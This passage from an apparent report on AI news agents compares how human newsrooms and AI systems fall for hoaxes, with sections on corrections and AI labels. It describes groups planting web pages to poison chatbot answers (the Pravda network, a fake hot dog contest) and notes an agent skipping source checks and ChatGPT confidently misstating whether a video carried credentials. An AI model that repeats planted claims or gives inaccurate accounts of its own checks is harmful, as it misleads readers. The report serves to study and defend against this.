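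The test would be large but manageable. The newsroom would need about 100 planted errors at each workload to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent. If one story in 20 contains an error, that means 2,000 stories at each workload. Ten editors would get through them in ten days at the slower pace and four days at the faster one. The test would take longer if it also compared different kinds of error or accounted for differences in skill between editors.

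Suppose editors found 80 per cent of the errors at 20 stories a day and 30 per cent at 50. If one story in 20 contained an error, each editor would miss an average of 0.2 errors a day at the slower pace and 1.75 of 2.5 at the faster one. The newsroom would publish two and a half times as many stories and nearly nine times as many errors. Requiring a person to approve every story would then do little good without a limit on how many she approves. If editors instead found 90 per cent of the errors at the faster pace, the critics would be wrong about fatigue, at least over a few days. If editors found few errors at either pace, the operator would do better to give each of them a handful of the riskiest stories and time to make phone calls.

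The newsroom should also give some of the drafts to the reporters who covered the events, and run an automated checker on every draft. The reporters' results would show how much Bergens Tidende's success depends on already knowing the story. The checker's results would show which errors editors find that software misses, and therefore what an operator loses by publishing without editors.

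## Which checks stop a hoax

A hoax is harder to catch than a quotation an AI model invents by mistake, because somebody has deliberately made the hoax to look true, and often to be repeated. Hoax amplification happens when publishers spread such a story further by repeating it without checking its origin.

People disagree about why hoaxes get through. Some think newsrooms have good enough checks but skip them under pressure. Others think a good fake can pass the checks, so more diligence wouldn't help. If skipping is the main problem, agents might do better than people, since a program can run the same check at any hour. But if the checks themselves fail, agents will publish the hoax even after running every check.

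### How news sites handled rumours in 2014

The fullest evidence of skipped checks comes from Craig Silverman's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015), a report for Columbia University's Tow Center. From August to November 2014, Silverman and a research assistant searched Twitter, Google alerts and rumour-tracking sites for factual claims that nobody had yet confirmed or disproved. They looked up articles about each claim on Google News, recorded whether the headline and the text presented it as true, as false or as something people were saying, and then watched the articles for changes. The database held 1,660 articles about 113 claims.

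Most of the articles repeated a claim without adding any reporting. Many writers hedged to protect themselves. In a sample of 655 hedged headlines, 29 per cent used "report" or a variant such as "reportedly", which usually meant that another site had published the claim first. About 10 per cent turned the claim into a question. For 77 of the 113 claims, at least one site stated the claim as fact in a headline but not in the article below it. Ten sites did this with a Florida woman's false claim that a surgeon had given her a third breast.

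Silverman also checked whether outlets followed up on six claims after the truth came out. By his counts, 49 of 80 did. All ten outlets that had reported that Hewlett-Packard planned to split followed up when the company confirmed it. Only two of ten did so after officials denied that Islamic State fighters had been caught crossing the Mexican border. Most outlets that followed up published a new article and left the old one unchanged.

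The researchers searched for rumours, so their figures can't show how often newsrooms skip checks in general. But they do show that skipping checks was common at well-known outlets. Silverman convincingly explains that a site that publishes first gets the readers and keeps them even if the story turns out to be false.

### Many reports, one origin

On 2 September 2014 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, relied on unnamed officials to report that Islamist militias had taken nearly a dozen airliners from Tripoli's airport and might use them in terrorist attacks. The story reached several continents, but only two of the 19 follow-up articles that Silverman's team logged added any reporting. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for evidence and found posts on an aviation forum suggesting that airlines had moved at least some planes before the airport fell. Two months later, nothing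 had emerged to support the original story.

A reader who searched for the missing planes would have found 20 articles and might reasonably have felt sure of the story. This is an example of circular sourcing, in which many reports rest on one origin. In the strictest form, the first site cites the others to confirm its own story.

How much a further report should add to anyone's confidence depends on how its publisher treats false claims:

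> odds after the report = odds before × (chance of publishing if true ÷ chance of publishing if false)

A site that copies whatever its rivals publish is as likely to run a false claim as a true one. The probability that it runs a true claim, divided by the probability that it runs a false one, is therefore 1, and its report doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, however many such sites run it. If a site calls the airport and drops half of the false claims it checks, but none of the true ones, this fraction is 2 and its report doubles the odds.

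An editor can test for circular sourcing by following each report's attribution back until she reaches one that cites nobody else, then counting the separate origins. Software can do this quickly where sites link to their sources. Tracing is harder when a site rewrites a story without credit, because the copy looks like independent reporting, but shared mistakes can reveal the copying. If five articles misspell the airport manager's name in the same way, they probably have the same origin.

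### Three newsroom failures

On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI released photographs of two suspects. According to WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013), someone on Reddit soon posted the second suspect's picture next to one of Sunil Tripathi, a student missing for a month. Within hours, Twitter user Greg Hughes wrote that police had named the suspects over their radio as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Longreads recounts that a television journalist in Hartford repeated the claim seven minutes later and a BuzzFeed journalist passed it on to his 90,000 followers.

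The police had not named Tripathi, who had nothing to do with the bombing. Alexis Madrigal, who traced the error for The Atlantic, found that an officer had spelled out the surname Mulugeta on the radio that night and added "M as in Mike". Tripathi's family learned within days that he was dead. Nieman Lab reported that Reddit's general manager apologised for what he called a "witch hunt".

A call to the police would have stopped this. The journalists could also have asked Hughes for a recording, but even a genuine one wouldn't have been enough, because officers read out names over the radio for many reasons. The New York Post made a similar mistake that week when it printed a front-page photograph of two young men at the marathon under the words "Bag Men" and reported that the FBI was looking for them. Neither was a suspect, and the paper later paid them a settlement. It would probably have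 run a different front page if it had asked investigators whether they suspected the men.

Five days after the FBI released its photographs, hackers took over AP's main Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April they posted: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by about 143 points, or 1 per cent, before recovering. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly erased $136.5 billion of the S&P 500's value.

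The hoax tweet came from AP's real account, so checking the sender would not have exposed it. Newsrooms could have caught it by looking for the news somewhere the hackers didn't control. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, which newsrooms around the world could consult in seconds. AP could also have made the account harder to steal, since the hackers had first sent its staff phishing emails.

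A rule that held any report of an attack for ten minutes, unless a second channel confirmed it, would also have stopped the hoax. AP issued a denial at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the false message. RuntimeWire took about as long, six minutes, to produce a story from a conference transcript, so without such a rule it could publish a similar hoax at around the time the denial came out.

A video posted on YouTube in November 2014 showed a boy, apparently in Syria, running through gunfire, falling as if shot, then getting up and leading a girl to safety. Millions watched the "Syrian hero boy", and news sites in several countries ran the video, some noting that they couldn't verify it. Lars Klevberg, a Norwegian film director, then told the BBC that he had filmed it in Malta with actors. The film-makers had reposted it with "hero" in the title because an earlier upload had attracted little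 attention.

An expert who only watched the video could judge whether the scene was plausible, but not where it was filmed. The journalists' usual questions about who uploaded a video, and when and where it was made, would have been more useful, because nobody could name the boy, the street or the day. An editor who insisted on answers before publishing would not have run the story, even without knowing that the video was filmed in Malta.

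In all three cases, somebody skipped a simple check. But famous hoaxes are a biased sample, because we only know about the ones that someone exposed, often with the same check the newsroom had skipped. A hoax that passes every check stays in the archive as news, so we can't conclude from these cases that checks rarely fail.

### When a debunking spreads the hoax

A newsroom that has identified a hoax still has to decide whether to report it. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Whitney Phillips argued that even critical coverage can help hoaxers. A false story that circulates among a few hundred people reaches far more when a newspaper debunks it. The hoaxers get the attention they wanted, and other outlets feel obliged to cover the story too. Phillips advised reporters that they should usually leave a story alone if it hadn't spread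 beyond the group where it began.

Some psychological evidence supports Phillips's view. Silverman describes a study in which people thought worse of a man called Bob Talbert after reading an invented headline stating that he was not linked with the Mafia.

A harmless case in Silverman's database also fits the argument. In September 2014 a web developer made a joke picture of a pumpkin-spice condom with the Durex brand on it. Only four news sites had covered it when Durex denied making one. Sixteen articles then debunked it, and they got most of the shares. Silverman counts this as his most successful debunking. But many readers must have first heard of the condom from an article explaining that it didn't exist, which would be a poor result if the hoax were a false accusation against a private person.

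The reply to Phillips is that silence leaves the hoax unopposed. In 2013 thousands of Swedes shared a Facebook post claiming that a dentist's ex-boyfriend had beaten her to death and that the press was hiding the murder because he was an immigrant. Jack Werner of the newspaper Metro searched court records and directories and found that the dentist didn't exist. If he had kept quiet, anyone who searched for her would have found only the lie, and the lack of coverage would have seemed to confirm it.

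Phillips's test can accommodate this case, since the post had already spread widely. It is hard to judge when a hoax has spread far enough, and an agent could help by counting how many separate groups are sharing it. But an agent that automatically published a debunking of every hoax it found would publicize hundreds of obscure lies.

### Pages planted for machines

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours both ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating his claims. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat them. Other chatbots sometimes noted that the article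 might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire.

The test was easy to pass in one respect, because nobody else had written anything about the subject that could contradict him. Researchers call this a data void. But a news agent looks for things nobody else has reported, so it will meet data voids all the time. A claim that a small-town councillor has resigned might appear on only one page, whether or not it is true.

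Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with a page of her own and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because several other pages now mentioned his victory, including his BBC article exposing the trick. If he is right, the debunking made the false claim look better supported to a machine. This is a new version of Phillips's problem, because a person who read the BBC article would at least learn that the contest was fake.

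More serious claims can also get through. Gray (2026) reports in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that a Reddit group that deliberately plants falsehoods once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Any news agency's front page would have contradicted the claim, so the failure was closer to a skipped check than to a data void.

A rule requiring two separate origins would have stopped the hot dog story. It would do less against the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copy and translate Russian propaganda. The Decoder reports that the network used 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. A program that counts websites can treat those domains as 150 separate sources. Most of the network's pages have fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, so its apparent purpose is to supply propaganda to AI systems.

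In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, using 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation 48 per cent of the time, gave inconclusive answers 18 per cent of the time, and repeated the claims in the remaining third of cases. NewsGuard's method includes leading questions and requests from someone who wants to spread the falsehood, so chatbots would probably repeat false claims less often to ordinary users. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated false claims and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They blamed data voids more than deliberate manipulation of the models.

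Better models haven't clearly removed the problem. *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025) reported that even the latest "reasoning" models were vulnerable, but chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda in the more recent test by NPR and NewsGuard. Widely known propaganda is easier to debunk because fact-checkers have already written about it, whereas they are unlikely to have examined a false page about a swimming pool.

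### When AI tools cite AI-written pages

AI tools cite some pages that were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of 19,154 of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which classed about 16 per cent as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 28 per cent, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 7 per cent.

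The true figure is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23 per cent (16 ÷ 0.69). *RAG Collapse* (2026), which used different questions, estimated that 39 per cent of ChatGPT's references were AI-generated in January 2026 and 43 per cent in June. The gap between the two papers suggests the share depends heavily on what people ask.

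An AI-written page can be accurate, but news agents face a new kind of circular sourcing, in which an error can spread without any person intending a hoax or believing the claim. Suppose a model misreads a council paper and writes that the swimming pool will close on 1 June, and three other sites' agents rewrite the article. When a checking agent later searches for the closing date, it finds four pages that give 1 June, all based on the first model's mistake.

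Blocking AI-written pages would be a crude solution, and labels are little help in finding them. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no disclosure of AI authorship on any of them. The 25 most-cited websites supplied only 3 per cent of the AI-written sources, so an agent could avoid most AI-written pages by using only a short list of established sites. But it would then miss stories that first appeared in small outlets, such as a parish newsletter.

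How much of a page an agent reads also matters. In the newsroom experiment by Kraishan and colleagues, a single Claude agent found an average of 15 sources per task and cited about four. For more than half of the sources it found, it never retrieved the full text. The other three designs didn't record which pages they consulted, so nobody could tell whether they had traced a claim to its origin. A model that decides for itself what to open can skip a check, even though software doesn't get tired.

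### Freelancers who don't exist

AI also helps hoaxers deceive human editors. In September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, asked freelance journalists for stories about private health care. "Victoria Goldiee" sent a promising idea, a list of respected publications she had written for, and quotations from people she said she had already interviewed. The editors decided to commission her.

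Hune-Brown then wondered how she had done so much work without a promise of payment. He searched for her name together with the Canadian magazines she had listed and found nothing. A doctor quoted in the pitch had never heard of her. He contacted people quoted in her published articles, and several said they had never spoken to her. When he raised this on the phone, she hung up. The Guardian, Dwell and other publications took down her work.

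None of these checks needed special skill. The other editors seem to have skipped them partly because the invented quotations were plausible, as they were in Fjell-Ljom's AI summaries. The editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland said the quotations were what he would have expected those people to say. One professor agreed that she might have said the words attributed to her.

The pitch also suited Hune-Brown suspiciously well, and he suspects that a model had rearranged the wording of his request. *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) describes a similar experience. The journal's editors are fairly confident that they published an AI-written piece, though the contributor denies it, and they think they overlooked its flaws because it matched their beliefs. Editors may therefore need to be most careful with the pitches they like best.

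Calling one person quoted in each pitch takes a few minutes and is hard to defeat, provided the editor finds the phone number herself. A conversation with the writer is weaker evidence. Goldiee agreed to a video call, changed it to a voice call ten minutes before it began, and then answered most of Hune-Brown's questions without hesitation. A suspicious freelancer also agreed to a video call when an editor at The Tyee (2026) asked for one.

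### A fake story about AI and newspapers

Ben Werdmuller, a technologist who writes about the news business, fell for a false story on a site called The Editorial. The story claimed that a conservative media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced their journalists with AI and collapsed. It included exact details, such as a retired teacher in Grove Hill who supposedly printed her own newsletter for 73 subscribers at $20 a year.

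Werdmuller wrote about the story in *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*. After a reader alerted him, he put a correction above the post. Some of the newspapers that had supposedly closed still appeared to exist, and he doubted whether the site's journalists were real. Searching for two or three of the papers would have revealed the problem in minutes, but the story looked like careful work and confirmed something he and many of his readers already feared.

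His account of what happened to him is solid, since the original post and the correction are both still online. His explanation is more speculative. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, he suggests that the site's purpose is to get AI models to absorb its articles about Taiwan and Africa, which favour China. Stories about journalism would attract links from journalists, which would make the site look trustworthy to a machine. His evidence is mainly the site's choice of subjects. He admits that he may be wrong and that the owner, apparently a Finnish businessman working alone, may be running an experiment.

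### Old failures and new ones

Agents could have made some of the missing checks more easily than the people involved, but not all of them:

| Hoax | Check that would have stopped it | Could an agent make the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi named as a bomber | Ask the police whether they suspect him | Only if the police answer it |
| AP's hacked account | Look at AP's news wire | Yes, in seconds |
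| "Syrian hero boy" | Find the first uploader, the place and the date | Partly; someone has to question the uploader |
| Germain's hot dog contest | Look for a second origin | Yes |
| Goldiee's articles | Ask the people quoted | Only if they reply |
| The 47 Alabama newspapers | Look up some of the papers | Yes |

People and agents both mistake repetition for confirmation, trust familiar names or accounts too much, and more readily accept stories they expected. A newsroom can write much the same rules for both, such as counting a story's origins instead of the articles that repeat it, and confirming alarming news through a second channel.

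Other failures are largely new. A hoaxer can now write for machines alone, on pages that almost no human visits, so few readers will notice anything odd and complain. Debunking a false claim can strengthen it in an AI system's search results. A model can also encounter its own mistake in what looks like independent evidence. Because different models often make the same errors, one planted page may deceive many agents within minutes, whereas the 2014 hoaxers had to persuade one editor at a time.

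The evidence so far suggests that people fall for hoaxes more often because they skip checks, and AI agents because their checks fail. But the human evidence comes from famous embarrassments, while the AI evidence comes mostly from tests of chatbots answering questions. Nobody seems to have given journalists and AI news agents the same hoaxes under the same conditions.

### An experiment to compare them

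Researchers could build a closed copy of part of the web, so that the hoaxes couldn't spread outside it, and fill it with 100 hoaxes and 100 true stories that look equally surprising. The hoaxes would include single planted pages, many rewrites of one false report, messages from hacked accounts, staged videos and invented experts. They would have to be new, because a model might have seen known hoaxes, such as the Syrian boy, in training. The true stories are needed because a newsroom that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

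Some journalists would have ten minutes to decide whether to publish each story, and others would have two hours. Covering all 200 stories under both limits would take about 433 hours, or less than 22 hours each for 20 journalists. The agents would receive the same stories and time limits. Actors would play the police, witnesses and experts. They would answer everybody in one round and ignore the agents in another, as real sources tend to. The difference between the rounds would show how much worse an agent does when people won't talk to it.

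The researchers would also record which checks each participant made. Suppose *s* is the share of hoaxes for which a participant skips the decisive check, and *f* is the share that get through when the participant makes it. If a skipped check always leads to publication, then:

> share of hoaxes published = s + (1 − s) × f

Suppose the journalists skip the check for 40 per cent of hoaxes and miss 5 per cent of the hoaxes they do check, so they publish 43 per cent in total. Suppose the agents skip it for only 2 per cent but miss 40 per cent of those they check, so they publish 41 per cent. The totals are almost the same, but the remedies differ. A compulsory hold would cut the journalists' figure to about 5 per cent but leave the agents' at 40 per cent. The agents would need evidence that the hoaxer can't plant, such as a document direct from the council or a person who can ring the pool.

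## Whether labels and corrections reach the people who were misled

Some false stories will get past any set of checks. People who defend publishing before a story is fully checked accept this, and rely on a label or later correction to undo any false beliefs. Researchers have studied how often newspapers correct their errors and how much corrections change beliefs, but they know little about how many misled readers see a correction.

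### How few errors newspapers correct

To measure accuracy, Scott Maier, a journalism professor and former newspaper reporter, and his team collected local articles from 14 American newspapers and sent each one to a source it named, with a questionnaire listing types of error. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, report that 3,287 of 4,800 sources replied, and that these sources found at least one factual error in 48 per cent of the stories. Misquotations were the most common, affecting 21 per cent of stories. The sources considered most errors fairly minor, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

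Sources can be wrong too. Tillinghast found in *Newspaper Errors* that reporters disputed most of the errors sources alleged. A councillor who regrets a remark may well call an accurate quotation a misquotation. A source can also miss errors in parts of the story he knows nothing about.

Slate reports that sources identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories from ten newspapers. Maier then looked for corrections and found that the papers had corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2 per cent. No paper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories.

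The papers didn't know about most of the errors. Maier explains in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper. Many of the others thought the error was too small to matter, and some thought nothing would come of it or feared that the paper would retaliate. The papers corrected only four of the 130 stories that sources said they had complained about.

These figures come from printed newspapers about 20 years ago. Online publishers can fix an error much more easily, but they can also do it without telling readers. Nobody seems to have repeated Maier's study with AI-written news.

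### What three corrections can show

RuntimeWire, the one-person AI news site, had issued three corrections by August 2026, after about 1,627 articles. That looks impressive, but the number of corrections depends on how many errors a publisher admits as well as how many it makes:

> expected corrections = stories × share with an error × share of flawed stories that the publisher corrects

At the rates Maier found, a newspaper would have published about 15 corrections (1,627 × 0.48 × 0.019). RuntimeWire therefore probably makes fewer errors than those newspapers did, or corrects a smaller share of them. Each of these combinations would produce three corrections:

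| Share of stories with an error | Flawed stories out of 1,627 | Share of flawed stories corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 781 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 163 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 16 | 18% |
| 0.18% | 3 | 100% |

The site could have three flawed stories or several hundred. Three corrections is also a small enough count for chance to matter, since a site that averages three in such a period will issue between one and six about nine times in ten.

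A publisher that looks harder for errors will publish more corrections. Nieman Reports notes that after National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page listed nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. Its journalism had presumably not become that much worse. Readers who judge a site by its number of corrections may therefore prefer one that hides its mistakes.

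### How far a correction changes belief

Suppose 10 of 100 readers already think the swimming pool will close on 1 June. After reading a false story, 60 think so, and after a correction, 30 do. The correction has changed 30 people's minds, but 20 more people believe the false date than before the story. The share of the false impression that remains is:

> (belief after correction − belief before story) ÷ (belief after story − belief before story) = (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 40%

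Mixing up these quantities can make corrections look useless. In a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, pointed out that the meta-analysis had pooled how much people corrected their beliefs, counted as positive, with how much of the false belief persisted, counted as negative. In the swimming pool example, the average of +30 and −20 is only +5, although the correction changed half of the believers' minds.

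Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, he found that people did correct their beliefs, but only partly. He warns against quoting even the separate averages, because the underlying studies differ so much.

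The meta-analysts' answer, *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), explains that they wanted to weigh a correction's success against its failure, so a score of zero means the misinformation was corrected as much as it persisted. That is a coherent measure, but an editor deciding whether to publish a correction needs to know whether it will help, and a correction that scores zero can still help a lot.

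Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, and worse after a delay or when people had encountered the falsehood several times. A publisher should therefore correct its own errors, and do it before other sites copy them.

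An American experiment based on a real retraction also suggests that corrections work better when they come from the publisher. Researchers showed 2,862 people an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for Islamic State. Among people who saw no correction, 63 per cent thought the claim was accurate, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw CBC retract the story and 53 per cent of those who saw an outsider question it.

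The effect of a correction may not last. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Short reminders made the effects last longer. Few editors would like repeating a correction, but a news site could fairly easily run one in its newsletter twice, a week apart.

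### What an admission costs the publisher

CBC's retraction reduced people's trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, a small loss compared with the improvement in what they believed. The outsider's criticism also reduced trust in CBC, by 0.06 points, so staying silent wouldn't have fully protected it.

de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026), in *Explain Yourself*, tested corrections to science and technology articles on 178 people. Readers who saw a correction thought less of the author's expertise. Explaining why corrections are valuable increased trust in the author and the article, and offset some of the damage to trust in journalism. With only about 45 people in each of the four groups, the size of these effects is uncertain.

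Uncorrected errors also reduce trust, but mainly among people who notice them. In the American survey that Porlezza and colleagues describe, sources who found more factual errors in a story rated the newspaper as less credible (a correlation of −0.24). Most other readers never learn of the error. A publisher that cares only about its reputation may therefore protect it better by not publishing corrections, which is a good reason to make corrections a duty.

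### How an AI label changes belief

Unlike a correction, a label is visible when people first read the story. But it indicates how the story was made, not whether it is true.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. Half of them saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it. The study ran in mid-2024, when many participants knew little about generative AI, and the effect was weaker among people who had first read a short explanation of the technology.

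That experiment can't show whether labels help people tell true stories from false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by showing 1,354 people true and false news posts, some with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones. Labels on the AI images made people less likely to believe the accompanying false claims, as lawmakers hope. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Readers seem to treat unlabelled posts as more trustworthy when other posts carry labels.

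This is a serious problem for news. A genuine photo with a false caption, like the one people shared during Hurricane Sandy, would correctly have no AI label, and the lack of a label might make the caption more convincing.

Other experiments have had different results. When 433 people in China read posts about health, an AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, perhaps because many of the readers considered AI objective. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports that, in another experiment, AI labels didn't stop political messages from persuading people. A label's effect therefore probably depends on the subject and on what readers already think of AI. None of these experiments suggests that a label can replace a correction.

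Publishers may still have a selfish reason to use labels. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing the use of AI at the start made the message less credible, and people remembered 17 per cent less of it. But early disclosure protected the credibility of the institution behind the message. An agent's operator could reasonably accept that readers will believe each story slightly less if labelling it helps avoid a scandal later.

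### Whether the label survives an upload

Readers can't react to a label that a social media platform removes or never displays. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested whether platforms keep and show such labels, using a video from OpenAI's Sora. The original carried Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, which named OpenAI and stated that AI had made the video. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

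Larger tests suggest that platforms have improved since then. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts in its first audit, also in October 2025. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, when LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the AI content, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

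Labels go missing partly because platforms look for different signals. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, a news industry standards body, reports that Instagram seemed to read an older type of photo metadata but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the more complex version that Google used. The same picture could therefore be labeled on one platform but not on another, even if its metadata was intact at upload.

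Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on 21 September 2026, after the EU's labelling rules took effect. They used ten AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads had a label:

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
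| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Fifteen of the 17 original files had signals that free tools could detect, so missing signals explain only a few of the failures. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detection tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file. A video downloaded from one platform and reposted on another will therefore often lack the information that the second platform needs.

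The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts about subjects such as wars, floods, elections and AI itself, and examined 500 of them closely. Only a third of the deepfakes they identified had a label from the platform, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and people can't always recognise AI content, but these are the posts where a label would matter most.

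A platform that removes Content Credentials also removes a newspaper's signed record of a genuine photo. Users can also remove credentials by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that saving a Sora video from a web page with "Save as" produced a copy without them. When the tester gave ChatGPT a clip that still had its credentials, ChatGPT confidently replied that there were none.

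### False alerts under a trusted name

Apple's AI news alerts show how hard it is to correct an error that goes straight to readers. In late 2024 some iPhones began condensing several notifications from an app into a short summary on the lock screen. In December a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. A summary of New York Times alerts said Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for him. In January another BBC summary called Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final.

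The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary, then suspended these summaries for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025.

The BBC's story about Mangione was accurate, but Apple's software generated a false summary of it on readers' phones. The BBC therefore had nothing to correct in its story and no way of knowing who had received the false summary. Anyone who tapped the alert would have discovered the mistake, but people often glance at a lock screen and put the phone away. Apple prevented further errors by suspending the feature, but it doesn't appear to have sent a correction to people who had already seen a false summary.

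Bloomberg had more control over its AI summaries, which it began placing above its articles in January 2025. The New York Times reported on 29 March that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them that year. One gave the wrong timing for some of President Trump's tariffs. Bloomberg said that 99 per cent of its summaries met its editorial standards, and that its journalists could remove any that didn't.

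Even that success rate allows a lot of errors. If Bloomberg published only 100 summaries a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean one substandard summary a day, or about 73 between mid-January and the end of March. That is twice the number of corrections the Times counted, though some of the substandard summaries may have been badly written rather than false. Bloomberg's corrections were public, and readers could find the accurate version in the article below, but someone who read only the summary and left would have missed both the correction and the article.

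### Copies that never receive the correction

Even an operator that sends a correction everywhere the story went can't reach every copy. A feed reader may keep the version it first downloaded, and people who have already listened to a podcast episode won't hear the corrected recording.

News archives had a similar problem long before AI agents. Poynter (2007) warned that uncorrected newspaper errors were entering databases, from which bloggers and researchers would repeat them. But a researcher who copied an error usually named the article, so a careful reader could find the correction. AI tools often combine several pages into one answer, and many users don't open the links.

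Suppose a resident asks a chatbot on Monday when the pool will close, and the chatbot repeats the false date from an agent's story. The site corrects the story on Tuesday. The resident will learn of the correction only if she asks again, and even then the chatbot may rely on a stored copy or on another site's rewrite. The publisher doesn't know she asked. The AI company may have a record of her question and the pages the chatbot used, but chatbots don't normally contact people to correct earlier answers.

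Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to machines, already has a property for corrections, which a publisher could use to state what was wrong and when it changed. A news agent that had used the page could then check for corrections every few hours and update its own story. This would work only if AI companies and other publishers chose to read the property, and the correction still wouldn't reach someone who had already closed the chat.

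An agent that sends personal alerts has an advantage over a newspaper because it can record which accounts received each story. It could send the correction to the same accounts, with the same sound and in the same place on the screen. An operator that can send a false alert to 50,000 people can hardly argue that sending them a second alert to correct it would be impractical.

### Counting the people who saw both

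News organisations don't seem to publish the share of people exposed to an error who later saw the correction, which would be the most useful figure in this dispute. The nearest evidence is about outside fact-checks. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. A publisher's own correction should reach more of the people who were misled, because it can appear in the same place as the error, but nobody knows how many more.

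An operator would need to count each channel separately. With invented numbers, the results for the false closing date might be:

| Where people met the error | People exposed | Later saw the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 4,000 | 400 |
| Newsletter | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Feeds and translations | 1,000 | 50 |
| Podcast | 500 | 50 |
| AI answers | 1,500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,700 |

The correction reaches 17 per cent of the people exposed. In the CBC experiment, the retraction reduced the number of believers by about 70 per cent, from 63 to 19 in every 100. If this correction works as well, then:

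> share of false belief removed = share reached × share removed among those reached = 0.17 × 0.70 ≈ 12%

Perfect wording could raise that only to 17 per cent, while doubling the reach would raise it to 24 per cent, so an operator would gain more by improving delivery than by rewording the notice. Researchers can't observe this in laboratory experiments, because they make sure that participants see the correction.

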